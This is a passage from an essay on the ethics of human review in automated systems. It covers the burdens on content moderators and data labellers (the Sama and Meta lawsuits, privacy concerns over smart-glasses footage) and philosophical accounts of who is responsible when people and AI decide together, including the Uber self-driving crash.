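Volunteers who maintain free software have a similar problem. Suppose Tomás maintains a small program that thousands of websites use to display dates. Each week, fifteen people let their agents send him a correction. Each correction takes him 40 minutes to check, so he spends ten hours of his free time a week on them. He can learn from the senders' approval only that they wanted to send the corrections. Tomás is a human in the loop, since his checks keep faulty code off those websites, but he never agreed to do this work for the companies whose agents create it.

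Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets the automated check handle all of his own coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out. Kai has to face his colleagues afterwards, so he has a reason to be careful that a stranger writing to Tomás doesn't have. A developer could encourage some of that care by having the agent ask its user to look more closely at any message that will take up someone else's time. The developer could also limit how many businesses the agent contacts per task. With a limit of three bakeries per couple, Ivana would get 12 requests a week and spend three hours on them, though some couples would miss the cheapest cake.

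## What is owed to reviewers and to the people they review

Tomás could abandon his program tomorrow, and the worst thing he has to look at is bad code. Joseph needs his job to pay the rent, and on some days it requires him to watch people being killed. The network pays him to watch these videos so that its users don't have to see them. He also sees things that strangers wrote or filmed in private, often without knowing that anyone at the company might look.

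### Who does the work

Large platforms outsource much of this work. Sama moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi from 2019 to 2023, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*, and went on to label data for Meta's AI. In Barcelona, the Canadian firm Telus moderated posts for Meta in six languages. A union alleges in a lawsuit that wages there depended on the language a moderator worked in (The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026)).

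Former moderators in Nairobi say the pay was low. Sama has said it offered four times the local minimum wage, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), and Meta says its contractors must pay above the industry standard in each market. Both sides could be right, since even a high wage for Nairobi may be too low for a job that involves watching murders. Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions, gave Sama 3 points out of 10, which its researchers describe as barely decent work (PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*).

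Many real moderators have much less time than Joseph's 2.4 minutes per post. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that they often have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times per shift. At that pace, a moderator working eight hours without a break would make between 960 and 2,880 decisions.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check any of this. Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See While Using Meta’s AI* (2026) quotes Swedish journalists who interviewed one of Sama's data labellers in a Nairobi hotel and wrote that he "could lose everything" if his employer found out. Workers also described cameras throughout the office and a ban on mobile phones.

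### What the work does to people

In the same survey that describes the pace, over a third of moderators at an international company had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a quarter had low wellbeing. The results mostly matched those of an earlier anonymous survey of 167 moderators, 53% of whom had a clinical level of distress. Moderators who saw distressing material more often had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering.

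These surveys can't show how the same people would have felt in another job. Distressed moderators may have been more willing to respond, or the worst affected may already have quit. But the link between exposure and symptoms is what we would expect if the material does harm.

Employers usually respond by offering counselling. *Content moderator coping strategies* found that moderators who sought support from colleagues had less distress, whereas wellbeing services were not related to lower distress or trauma. The services may still help, since people who feel worse have more reason to use them, but an employer can't cite the offer of counselling as proof that its moderators are safe.

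*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed participants in a resilience programme for 18 months. Their secondary traumatic stress didn't rise significantly. Their burnout fell slightly, but so did their resilience. The stress result is also consistent with moderators being traumatised already at the start and staying that way.

According to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), the content reviewers who bear the greatest burden probably have the least access to care and to the research that could improve it.

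### The Kenyan lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. He alleges poor conditions and irregular pay, and says Sama fired him for trying to form a union. A second group sued in March 2023. Reports put its size at 184 to 187 people, and the case title lists one moderator "and 184 Others". These moderators accuse the companies of human trafficking, modern slavery and intentionally harming their mental health, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). They also say that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, would not consider them for the same jobs. They want $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each.

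Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no activities there and did not employ the moderators. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 but refused to order the companies to pay the moderators' salaries during the dispute. The labour court has since ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. This order is only a step in the proceedings, although allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presents it as a ruling in the moderators' favour. The case was back in court on 19 October 2026, still without a judgment on the main allegations. Thirty former moderators have also brought a claim for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

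In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was selling off its assets. If the moderators win against Sama alone, there may be little left to pay them, so their compensation may depend on whether the court also holds Meta liable. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, complains that outsourcing leaves workers seeking redress from a contractor while another company benefits. The organisation wants compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of the industry.

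### When the job ends

Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026. Both companies said that Meta had ended a contract, and neither blamed AI. The union in Barcelona calls the layoffs retaliation, because more than half of the workers had taken legal action over their pay. In Nairobi, a workers' organisation says Meta was punishing Sama's staff for talking to the press. Since Meta plans to replace outside vendors with AI, some of these jobs might have disappeared anyway, but nobody outside the companies can say how many.

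Joseph's decisions will remain useful to the network after he leaves. By reviewing 200 cases a day for 220 days a year, he produces 44,000 examples that can be used to train a model to do his job. In *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, Odongo likewise says that Sama's moderators helped train the platforms' algorithms.

Producing the examples may have left Joseph with nightmares, while the network keeps the money it saves by replacing him. The network could say that it has already paid for his decisions, as a buyer pays a carpenter once for a chair, but he still has at least a claim to know what they are for and to get treatment for as long as the symptoms last. One of the Kenyan petitioners says they still receive no mental-health care.

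### What consent can justify

Nobody forced Joseph to sign his contract, but he had few other ways to pay his rent. Need alone doesn't make consent worthless. A man with appendicitis has no good alternative to surgery, but he can still consent to it. His consent counts partly because the surgeon explains the risks and makes the operation as safe as she reasonably can.

Motaung accuses the companies of misrepresenting the job. If that's true, the moderators didn't agree to the work they ended up doing. But even an honest recruiter can't warn people about everything. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former science teacher who came across his friends' faces after a few weeks as a moderator. A person who agrees to see violence has hardly agreed to that, so he needs to be able to stop without losing his job.

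In an overview by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the researcher Milagros Miceli compares moderation to coal mining. A miner may accept a dangerous job, but the owner still has to ventilate the mine. Likewise, a moderator's consent can justify only the harm that remains after the employer has done what it reasonably can to reduce it, for instance by limiting the hours anyone spends on violent videos. The right limit isn't obvious, because it depends on how the harm builds up. If most of the damage comes from long exposure, ten people who watch for half an hour each will suffer less in total than one who watches for five hours, but if the first few videos do most of the damage, dividing the work will harm more people.

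The best argument for these jobs is that many workers would be worse off without them. Sama began as a non-profit that aimed to create jobs through technology, and it says its staff received living wages, medical benefits and on-site counselling (The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026)). Anyone who wants to close such an office for the workers' sake should be able to explain how those workers would then support their families.

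A job can be better than unemployment and still be unfair. Suppose decent treatment for trauma would add 50 cents an hour to the cost of each moderator, and the company could easily pay it. If it leaves out the treatment because it knows people will accept the job anyway, it takes advantage of their lack of alternatives. This argument is harder to make if the extra 50 cents would cause the company to move to another country. That threat also affects governments. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively taken Meta's side in another lawsuit. A standard that applied wherever the company hired moderators would give it less reason to move. Sama later said that it regretted taking on the moderation work.

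### Leaving the worst to software

If software recognises an exact copy of a known killing video, there is no good reason to make Joseph watch it again. The choice is harder for new videos. Suppose 10,000 violent videos a day reach reviewers, who mistakenly leave up 2% of them, while software would leave up 3%. Using the software would spare reviewers 10,000 viewings a day but leave another 100 videos online. If each of those gets 500 views before someone reports it, users would see violence 50,000 more times for each day's videos.

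Counting views makes the software look worse than it is, because a user can scroll past such a video, while Joseph has to watch it and may see a hundred a day. I'd accept somewhat more mistakes to spare him, but not in every category. In Ethiopia in 2021, Facebook posts named the chemistry professor Meareg Amare and accused him of links to a rebel group. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him. His son's lawsuit, which Gathimba discusses, alleges that Meta's algorithms amplified such posts. A model slightly worse at recognising incitement may lead to deaths, and such text is often easier for a reviewer to bear than a video.

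Platforms can also alter images before a moderator sees them. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues study this approach in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026). If a platform blurred videos or showed them in greyscale, Joseph could still recognise a beheading, but he might miss a caption or uniform that shows why someone posted it.

The duty to spare Joseph the videos doesn't require the network to dismiss him. If it moves him to appeals or ordinary disputes, the software has protected him. If it fires him, he is spared the videos but loses his wages.

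### Applying a rule that seems wrong

Suppose a government persuades the network to ban posts that name police officers who beat protesters. Joseph thinks the ban is wrong, but the posts keep arriving in his queue. A person is complicit if they knowingly contribute to a wrong that others have planned, and Joseph's clicks put this ban into effect.

A reviewer who enforces a bad rule might say that a colleague would remove the posts if he didn't. Even if that's true, every reviewer could say the same, and then all the posts would be removed and no one would be complicit. How much he is to blame depends more on how bad the rule is and what would happen to him if he refused. He can enforce a ban on mild swearing with a clear conscience, but if his decisions help the police find people they will torture, he may have a duty to refuse even if it means losing his job.

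Short of quitting, he could object to his supervisor or ask to skip such cases. He could also secretly leave the posts up, but then whether a user's post stayed up would depend on which reviewer got it. A colleague who disliked the exception for quoted slurs could use the same freedom against Ivana. So it is usually better to refuse openly, provided the network allows it. But one of Sama's workers said, "If you start asking questions, you are gone" (NDTV's *Meta Fires Kenyan Company Whose Workers Revealed Ray-Ban AI Glasses Recorded Users*). An employer that silences its reviewers this way takes on part of their responsibility for what they do.

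Workers who talk to journalists can also face their colleagues' anger. PressAfrik reports that some people at Sama blamed those who had spoken out for the loss of more than 1,000 jobs. But Meta ended the contract. It hasn't said that it did so because of the interviews, but if it did, most of the blame belongs to Meta.

### The people in the footage

Those interviews were about Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera and let the wearer ask an AI about what they see. In February 2026 the newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that Sama's workers labelled footage from the glasses to train Meta's AI. The workers had seen people having sex, using the toilet and showing their bank cards. In one video, a man put his glasses on the bedside table and left the room, then his wife came in and changed her clothes.

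Meta says it filters the footage before people review it, which can include blurring faces, but workers said this sometimes failed. Meta told the BBC that people review AI content to improve its products, and that it gets "clear user consent" for this (MyJoyOnline's *Meta in row after workers who say they saw smart glasses users*). The British data-protection regulator called the reports concerning and wrote to Meta, and on 31 March its Kenyan counterpart confirmed that it was investigating, according to HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026).

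It's doubtful that users gave clear consent. Under its British AI terms, Meta may review people's interactions with its AI, and the review may be "automated or manual (human)", the Bulgarian news site Vesti reports, citing the BBC. When the BBC asked about human review, Meta sent a link to its terms without saying which part applied. Fortune (2026) writes that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, whereas The Decoder says that users can't turn the processing off. They may mean different settings, but a buyer would have trouble working out which. The glasses can also mistake speech for a command and start the AI by accident, as UploadVR points out, and the wearer then doesn't know there is anything to review.

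The woman in the bedroom agreed to nothing. In the United States, buyers of the glasses sued Meta in March, and on 31 August their lawyers widened the complaint to include people the glasses had recorded. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) quotes the complaint's argument that even a bystander who agrees to be filmed hasn't agreed to let strangers overseas inspect the video. Meta denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

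In the EU, such a bystander may soon have less protection. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train* that member states support changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise "legitimate interest" as a basis for training AI. Legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without consent if the company's reasons outweigh the person's interests. The proposals would also remove an unconditional right to object, though that right helps little if a person doesn't know that a video of her exists.

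Chatbot users may be just as surprised. Contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots saw real names and other private information (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). According to UploadVR, Apple reviews Siri recordings only from users who opt in, Google lets Gemini users opt out, and Meta AI offers no opt-out. OpenAI tells the public that trained reviewers read conversations its software has flagged. These options and disclosures don't help users who never read about them. A short notice before the first conversation, saying that an employee or contractor may read it, would help them more than a paragraph in the terms.

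The secrecy in Sama's office partly protected the people in the footage, because a worker with a phone could have copied it. But it also kept those people from learning that anyone was watching. The workers who broke the secrecy told the public what kinds of videos they saw without saying who was in them. An employer has good reason to forbid its staff to identify users, but that doesn't justify forbidding them to describe their work.

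### Better decisions or more privacy

Many of the mistakes described so far happened because a reviewer saw too little context. Joseph needed to see the replies from Ivana's neighbours, and Google's reviewers needed to see the message from Mark's nurse. But routinely giving reviewers this context would let strangers read many medical messages.

Suppose reviewers wrongly punish the user in 8% of 10,000 cases, and reading 20 private messages per case would reduce this to 5%. That would spare 300 people, but reviewers would read 200,000 private messages, or about 667 for each mistake avoided. Reading that many might be justified before a company closes someone's only email account, but hardly before it removes a rude comment.

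In an appeal, the user can choose what the reviewer sees. Mark would gladly have shown Google the nurse's message, and the company could have let him attach it without opening the rest of his account. This doesn't work when a reviewer is checking whether someone is planning a shooting, since someone who is won't volunteer the evidence. In that case, a company could let reviewers open more of a conversation only when the threat looks serious, and keep a record of who opened it.

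Training is harder to justify than either of these, because the person in the footage gets nothing from the intrusion. A reviewer who reads Mark's messages might restore his account, but a labeller who marks the lamp and the bed in a stranger's bedroom makes a future product slightly better. Meta could have paid volunteers to film their own bedrooms instead.

### Ethical review that continues

University ethics committees must approve many studies involving people before the research begins. *Human computation requires and enables a new approach to ethical review* (Vepřek, Seymour and Michelucci, 2020) argues that these committees are poorly suited to human computation. Their rules come mostly from medicine, where researcher and subject are clearly distinct, but a volunteer who analyses data online may be both.

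They propose first deciding which projects need traditional review. For the rest, an ethics expert would work with the researchers instead of judging forms. She would open a working copy of the project and try the task as a participant. If a similar project had already passed, she would examine only the differences. She would take unclear questions to community volunteers, whose answers could lead to changes in the guidelines, and the whole discussion would go into a public archive. In 2020 the three were building this process into a platform called Civium, which they had already used to copy projects for experiments.

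At Ivana's network, this would mean having an outsider try Joseph's job before he had to do it. The outsider might notice that he can't skip a video, and she could try the job again whenever the network shortened his time per case. At Sama, she might have asked about the wife before thousands of clips had been processed.

The scheme would be harder to apply to moderation, though. A volunteer who dislikes a science project can leave, but Joseph may be afraid to criticise his employer in front of a panel. Using real footage in the working copy would also expose more people to it, so the expert would need scenes filmed by actors. Vepřek and colleagues mainly want to help researchers who want approval, and a company that expects a bad verdict could choose not to apply.

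Parts of this procedure already exist. Fairwork rates working conditions from outside, and the Oversight Board examines Meta's decisions about posts. But neither tries out a reviewer's task before a company gives it to a thousand people, and no large platform seems to have adopted the full procedure. Meta and Sama didn't mention an ethical review of any kind in their statements to the BBC about the glasses.

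## Who is responsible when many people and a machine decide together

Having an outsider try a reviewer's job in advance may prevent some mistakes, but not all. Suppose Leila repairs old sewing machines and sells them through a large online marketplace, earning about $700 a week. She fits some of them with new casings that carry the maker's logo, and the marketplace's model flags her shop for selling counterfeits. A reviewer named Ruth has 30 seconds to look at a score and three photos. She confirms the flag, and the software closes the shop. The marketplace admits its mistake ten weeks later, after Leila has lost about $7,000.

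At least four people helped to close the shop.

| Who | What they did | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeller | She marked photos of repaired machines as fakes. | Her instructions didn't mention repairs. | Her own labels |
| Anton, an engineer | He tested the model on a mix of shops and released it. | About 4% of its flags were wrong, but he expected reviewers to catch those. | The test and the release |
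| Claire, a manager | She set the limit of 30 seconds. | Reviewers had complained about it, but she believed the model was reliable. | The time limit |
| Ruth | She confirmed the flag. | She had seen the score and the photos. | This case, and she may escalate ten cases a day |

The model also keeps adjusting to reviewers' decisions, so it is no longer quite the one that Anton released.

Anton relied on the reviewers, and Claire relied on the model. Chiodo and colleagues warn of this combination, in which the person defers too much to the AI while its designers count on that person to keep it safe.

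### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson coined the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for something that many people helped cause. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three, also listed in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), are bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. The marketplace could use all four to avoid responsibility. Anton could call the error a bug, as if nobody could have prevented it. Customer service could tell Leila that "the system" had detected fakes. If another firm supplied the model, its contract might rule out any payment for harm.

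The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability and a weak response to reports of accidents. Any one of these alone might not have killed anyone, and the researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame a single person. But that doesn't mean nobody was responsible, because many of those involved could have acted differently.

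On this view, each person answers for her own contribution to the closing of Leila's shop. Their shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. If two guards fall asleep on the same night, one guard's lapse doesn't halve the other's guilt.

The main weakness of this approach is that it doesn't tell us how to weigh the contributions. The labeller followed her instructions and perhaps did nothing wrong. A company could also divide the work among so many people that each contribution seems too small to blame anyone for.

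When assigning responsibility, it helps to ask who has room for judgment. The encyclopedia describes how governments automated decisions about matters such as student loans and speeding tickets. A speed camera can't let a driver off with a warning, as a police officer can. Responsibility for such decisions has moved from front-line officials to the managers and computer experts who turn the rules into software. Similarly, a marketplace employee who might once have phoned Leila now has 30 seconds to choose between two buttons. Anton and Claire have most of the discretion that this employee lost, so they are a better place to start looking for responsibility than Ruth.

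### A gap where nobody is responsible

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that for some actions of machines, nobody can fairly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. A manufacturer hands over control of a device by specifying how it will behave, and whoever uses it as intended accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its manufacturer is to blame.

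A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building, so nobody could have predicted its behaviour. Some of these systems learn by trial and error, so their mistakes are a normal part of learning and don't show that anyone built them badly.

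Matthias's argument suggests that if Leila's shop closed because of something the model learned after its release, neither Anton nor anyone else is responsible for that mistake. Putting a human in the loop may not fill this gap in responsibility. Matthias discusses software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He says that requiring an expert to verify each diagnosis would be pointless, because anyone who had the expert wouldn't need the machine. The marketplace does have someone to check each case, but it doesn't give her time to verify much. She is responsible on paper, although she has little more control over the model than Leila does.

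The gap is probably smaller than Matthias suggests, though. Anton couldn't have predicted that the model would flag Leila, but he knew that about one flag in 25 was wrong. Matthias's own examples involve similar choices. The developers of the cancer software deliberately made false alarms more likely in order to miss fewer cancers. He also grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. A person who releases a system with a known error rate has some control over how many people it harms, even if he can't choose which ones.

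The remaining gap in responsibility covers errors that no reasonable test would have revealed, and it also closes with time. If the model starts to flag repairers and nobody could have foreseen it, perhaps nobody is to blame for the shops the marketplace closes that day, but somebody should have been watching if the closures continue for months.

### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates such a gap, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology. Even though nobody meant to close an honest shop, Leila can demand an explanation from the marketplace, resent Claire for ignoring the complaints and insist that someone correct the model. Under this approach, responsibility falls on whoever can respond properly to such demands, and it may range from answering for the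 decision to correcting it.

Some philosophers include the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders to treat artificial agents somewhat like dogs. A dog can do harm and its owner can correct it, but nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible. Deborah Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who build and use the technology. The marketplace should correct its model, but the correction won't return Leila's $7,000.

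A more serious difficulty for Tigard is that people can find someone to hold responsible and still choose the wrong person. If the practice is flexible enough to let them hold Claire responsible, it also lets them hold only Ruth responsible.

Matthias and Tigard may both be partly right, because "responsibility" covers several things. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish at least four gaps. There is a gap in *culpability* if nobody deserves blame for closing Leila's shop, and a gap in *moral accountability* if nobody involved can explain to her why it happened. There is a gap in *public accountability* if the marketplace can't explain it to a regulator or the public, and a gap in *active responsibility* if nobody feels obliged to prevent the next mistake. Matthias is mostly concerned with culpability. Even when nobody deserves blame, a company can fill the other three gaps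 by keeping records, giving reasons and putting someone in charge of preventing errors, so the lack of anyone to blame is a poor excuse for giving Leila no explanation.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, with autonomous weapons as a main concern. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises her responsibility for it.

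The marketplace bans counterfeits because they deceive buyers. Leila tells her customers exactly what she has repaired, so the reason for the ban doesn't apply to her. A system that tracked this reason would keep her shop open. But the Blog of the APA (2023), a site run by the American Philosophical Association, notes that a computer can only process the kinds of data it is equipped to receive. If the model takes in photos and prices but not repair receipts, Leila's receipts can't protect her shop. Ruth could have understood them, but they weren't on her screen. The system therefore fails the tracking condition even though a person confirms every closure.

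It also seems to fail the tracing condition, because no one person knows enough, although Anton, Claire and Ruth do between them. Anton understands the model but doesn't know how little time reviewers have. Claire knows about the time but not about the errors. Ruth may suspect both problems but has never seen the test results.

On this account, the executives who launched the system are responsible for running something that nobody properly understood. This charge is separate from that of closing Leila's shop, and it would apply even if the model had made no mistakes so far.

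The hardest question for this theory is whose reasons the system should track. The marketplace may prefer closing ten honest shops to facing one lawsuit from a famous brand, and software that did this would track the company's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that only morally relevant reasons count, but then someone has to decide which ones those are, and Leila will probably have no say. The marketplace could also easily imitate tracing by sending one employee on a course about the model and naming her as the person who understands it.

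### Responsibility without fault

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) deals with harm that arises from actions that are harmless in themselves. Suppose nobody had complained about the time limit and Anton's test had been as thorough as most. Anton meant to release a model, and Ruth meant to confirm a flag. Their actions together closed an honest shop, but it doesn't follow that they meant to. If responsibility depends only on people's intentions, nobody is responsible for the closure.

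Floridi therefore starts with the harm and works backwards. He borrows the idea from neural networks, which learn by sending information about an error back through the network and adjusting the connections that produced it. His procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Find the network of people and other agents that caused it.
3. Treat each of them as fully responsible, unless there is reason to make an exception.
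4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat this until the outcome is acceptable.

The third step resembles strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. Floridi also wants everyone to know the rule in advance, and to know that everyone else knows it. Anton would then have a reason to ask Claire about the time limit before anything went wrong.

Two Dutch rulings show how exceptions could work. Traffic rules there let two cyclists ride side by side. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that if a third joins them, all three are fully responsible, because each can easily end the violation. Another rule allowed three boats to moor next to each other on a river. When a fourth joined them, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, since it would have been much harder for the others to move.

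Claire resembles the cyclists, because she could change the time limit in a minute. The labeller is more like one of the first three boats. Ruth is harder to place. In eight hours without a break she sees 960 cases, and about 38 of the flags are wrong. Since she may escalate only ten, she couldn't have saved every honest shop by escalating, even if she had recognised them all.

Floridi acknowledges that it may seem unfair to hold people responsible for something they didn't intend. He replies that some situations are tragic, and that in others people have had fair warning. But even with a warning, Ruth still has only 30 seconds. He also concedes that a successful executive can oppose an immoral policy more easily than a young employee can, which is one reason he thinks each case needs judgment.

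He also worries that the rule may make people too cautious. If the marketplace held every reviewer fully responsible for every wrongful closure, many would stop confirming flags, and buyers would receive more fakes.

Both problems are less serious because Floridi wants to prevent harm rather than punish people. It seems fair to ask Ruth to report that 30 seconds is too short, even if she did nothing wrong, but it would be unfair to cut her pay because of Leila's shop. His theory is a good way to decide who should help repair a system, but it can't show who deserves blame.

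### The nearest human

Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the person who takes the blame.

One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error". The operators had shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But a pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The official report described systemic problems but still declared that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people hadn't failed.

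Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

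American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had begun to replace sensors of this kind because they iced up. The sensors on this plane had not yet been replaced.

The pilots did make a fatal mistake. A person in a moral crumple zone may be at fault, but she gets more blame than her control over the system justifies.

Rules can assign the blame to a person in advance. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though computers control most of the flight. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has worked correctly by that standard, and only the pilot can have failed. A marketplace could write a similar rule, under which its model works correctly as long as a person reviews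 each flag and every wrongful closure is the reviewer's error.

Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 overdoses became public, the New York Times ran a headline about a "Computer Mistake". One operator could have been blamed, since she later testified that she had got used to ignoring the machine's many cryptic error messages. Elish points out that the news came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operators also couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after accidents that attract immediate publicity.

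Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage. It shows convincingly that such misplaced blame occurs, but not how often.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. Chiodo and colleagues give the timings from the official investigation:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
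|---|---|
| 6 | The safety driver was looking down. |
| 5.6 | The software detected the woman, then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". |
| 1.5 | It first predicted a collision. |
| 0.2 | It warned the driver. |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel. |

The software could not classify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a designated place. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking system, but this was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Elish cites a report that the braking system would probably have stopped the car in time.

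Within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of probation.

Chiodo and colleagues write that all criminal and civil liability fell on her and none on Uber. That seems overstated, because Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family soon after the crash, although a settlement isn't a finding of liability.

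Police concluded that the driver had been streaming a television show, and a driver who was watching the road might have braked in time. If she was watching the show, she deserves a good deal of blame.

But Uber had put her in a job that people do badly. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes while she was supposed to hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. Research on pilots had shown long before that people pay less attention when a machine does most of the work. Google had already given up on cars that hand over to a person in an emergency, because it couldn't find a reasonable way to manage the handover. So Uber had good reason to expect that some of its drivers would stop paying attention, yet it switched off the automatic braking that might have compensated for their inattention. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. Judged by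 what they controlled and knew, the company's managers deserve at least as much blame as the driver, though no prosecutor charged them.

### Drivers and reviewers

Ruth's position resembles the driver's in some ways. In both jobs, the company decides how much time and information the person gets, and the person carries out the last step. If something goes wrong, it is easy to find out who was driving or who clicked the button.

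Unlike the Uber driver, Ruth has too much to do, and she makes mistakes all the time. Suppose she catches half of the 38 wrong flags she sees each day. The other 19 honest shops close, which adds up to nearly 4,200 in a year of 220 working days. Asking why the driver was looking down that evening makes much more sense than asking why Ruth got Leila's case wrong rather than another. Her mistakes are closer to a rate than to a series of separate accidents, and the marketplace largely determines that rate when it sets the time limit. A company should therefore bear more of the responsibility for a reviewer's mistakes than for a mistake like the driver's.

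The marketplace can also reopen a shop, whereas nobody can undo a death. Ruth may have closed the shop in 30 seconds, but it stayed closed for ten weeks because of how the marketplace handles appeals. If the marketplace had answered Leila's appeal within a day, she would have lost about $100, so most of her loss comes from the appeals process, which Ruth has no part in.

The two are also likely to be blamed in different ways. News websites and television channels repeatedly showed a video of the Uber driver's face, but Leila will never learn Ruth's name. If Elish is right that publicity matters, few reviewers will become notorious. Ruth is more likely to receive a low quality score, and the marketplace may use it to dismiss her without changing the time limit.

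The affected person can end up in the crumple zone too. Google reported that human drivers were at fault in nearly all accidents involving its self-driving cars. But Elish notes that other drivers had rear-ended the Google cars surprisingly often, perhaps because the cars drove so cautiously that people misjudged what they would do. Leila might similarly read in an email that her photos had "triggered" the system, as though she should have known how to photograph a sewing machine without setting off a counterfeit detector.

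### Does deeper involvement blur responsibility?

Suppose the marketplace gives Ruth 20 minutes for Leila's case. She asks the software for the seller's receipts, looks at some of them, asks about the casings, and then asks a follow-up question based on the answer. Chiodo and colleagues favour this kind of involved interaction, but think it unavoidably makes it harder to tell who contributed what.

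When Ruth gives only one answer at the end, everyone can see what she contributed. In a long exchange, her answers change what the software does next, and her questions change how she sees the case. Chiodo and colleagues think that even a complete record may not show where the decision went wrong.

Part of their argument is that ten questions with two possible answers each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, conversations, so it is hard to predict which one will take place. They then equate predicting what a process will do with explaining what it did, which seems wrong. Nobody can predict a whole game of chess, but a good player with a list of the moves can often tell which one lost it. Only one of the 1,024 conversations happened, and an investigator with a record of it could rerun the software ten times, changing one of Ruth's answers each time, to see which changes would have kept the shop open.

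Even with perfect records, this test would leave some uncertainty, which supports Chiodo and colleagues. If Ruth had given a different third answer, the software might have asked her a different fourth question, and she can only guess now how she would have answered it. If the software also behaves a little differently each time, the investigator will need many more runs.

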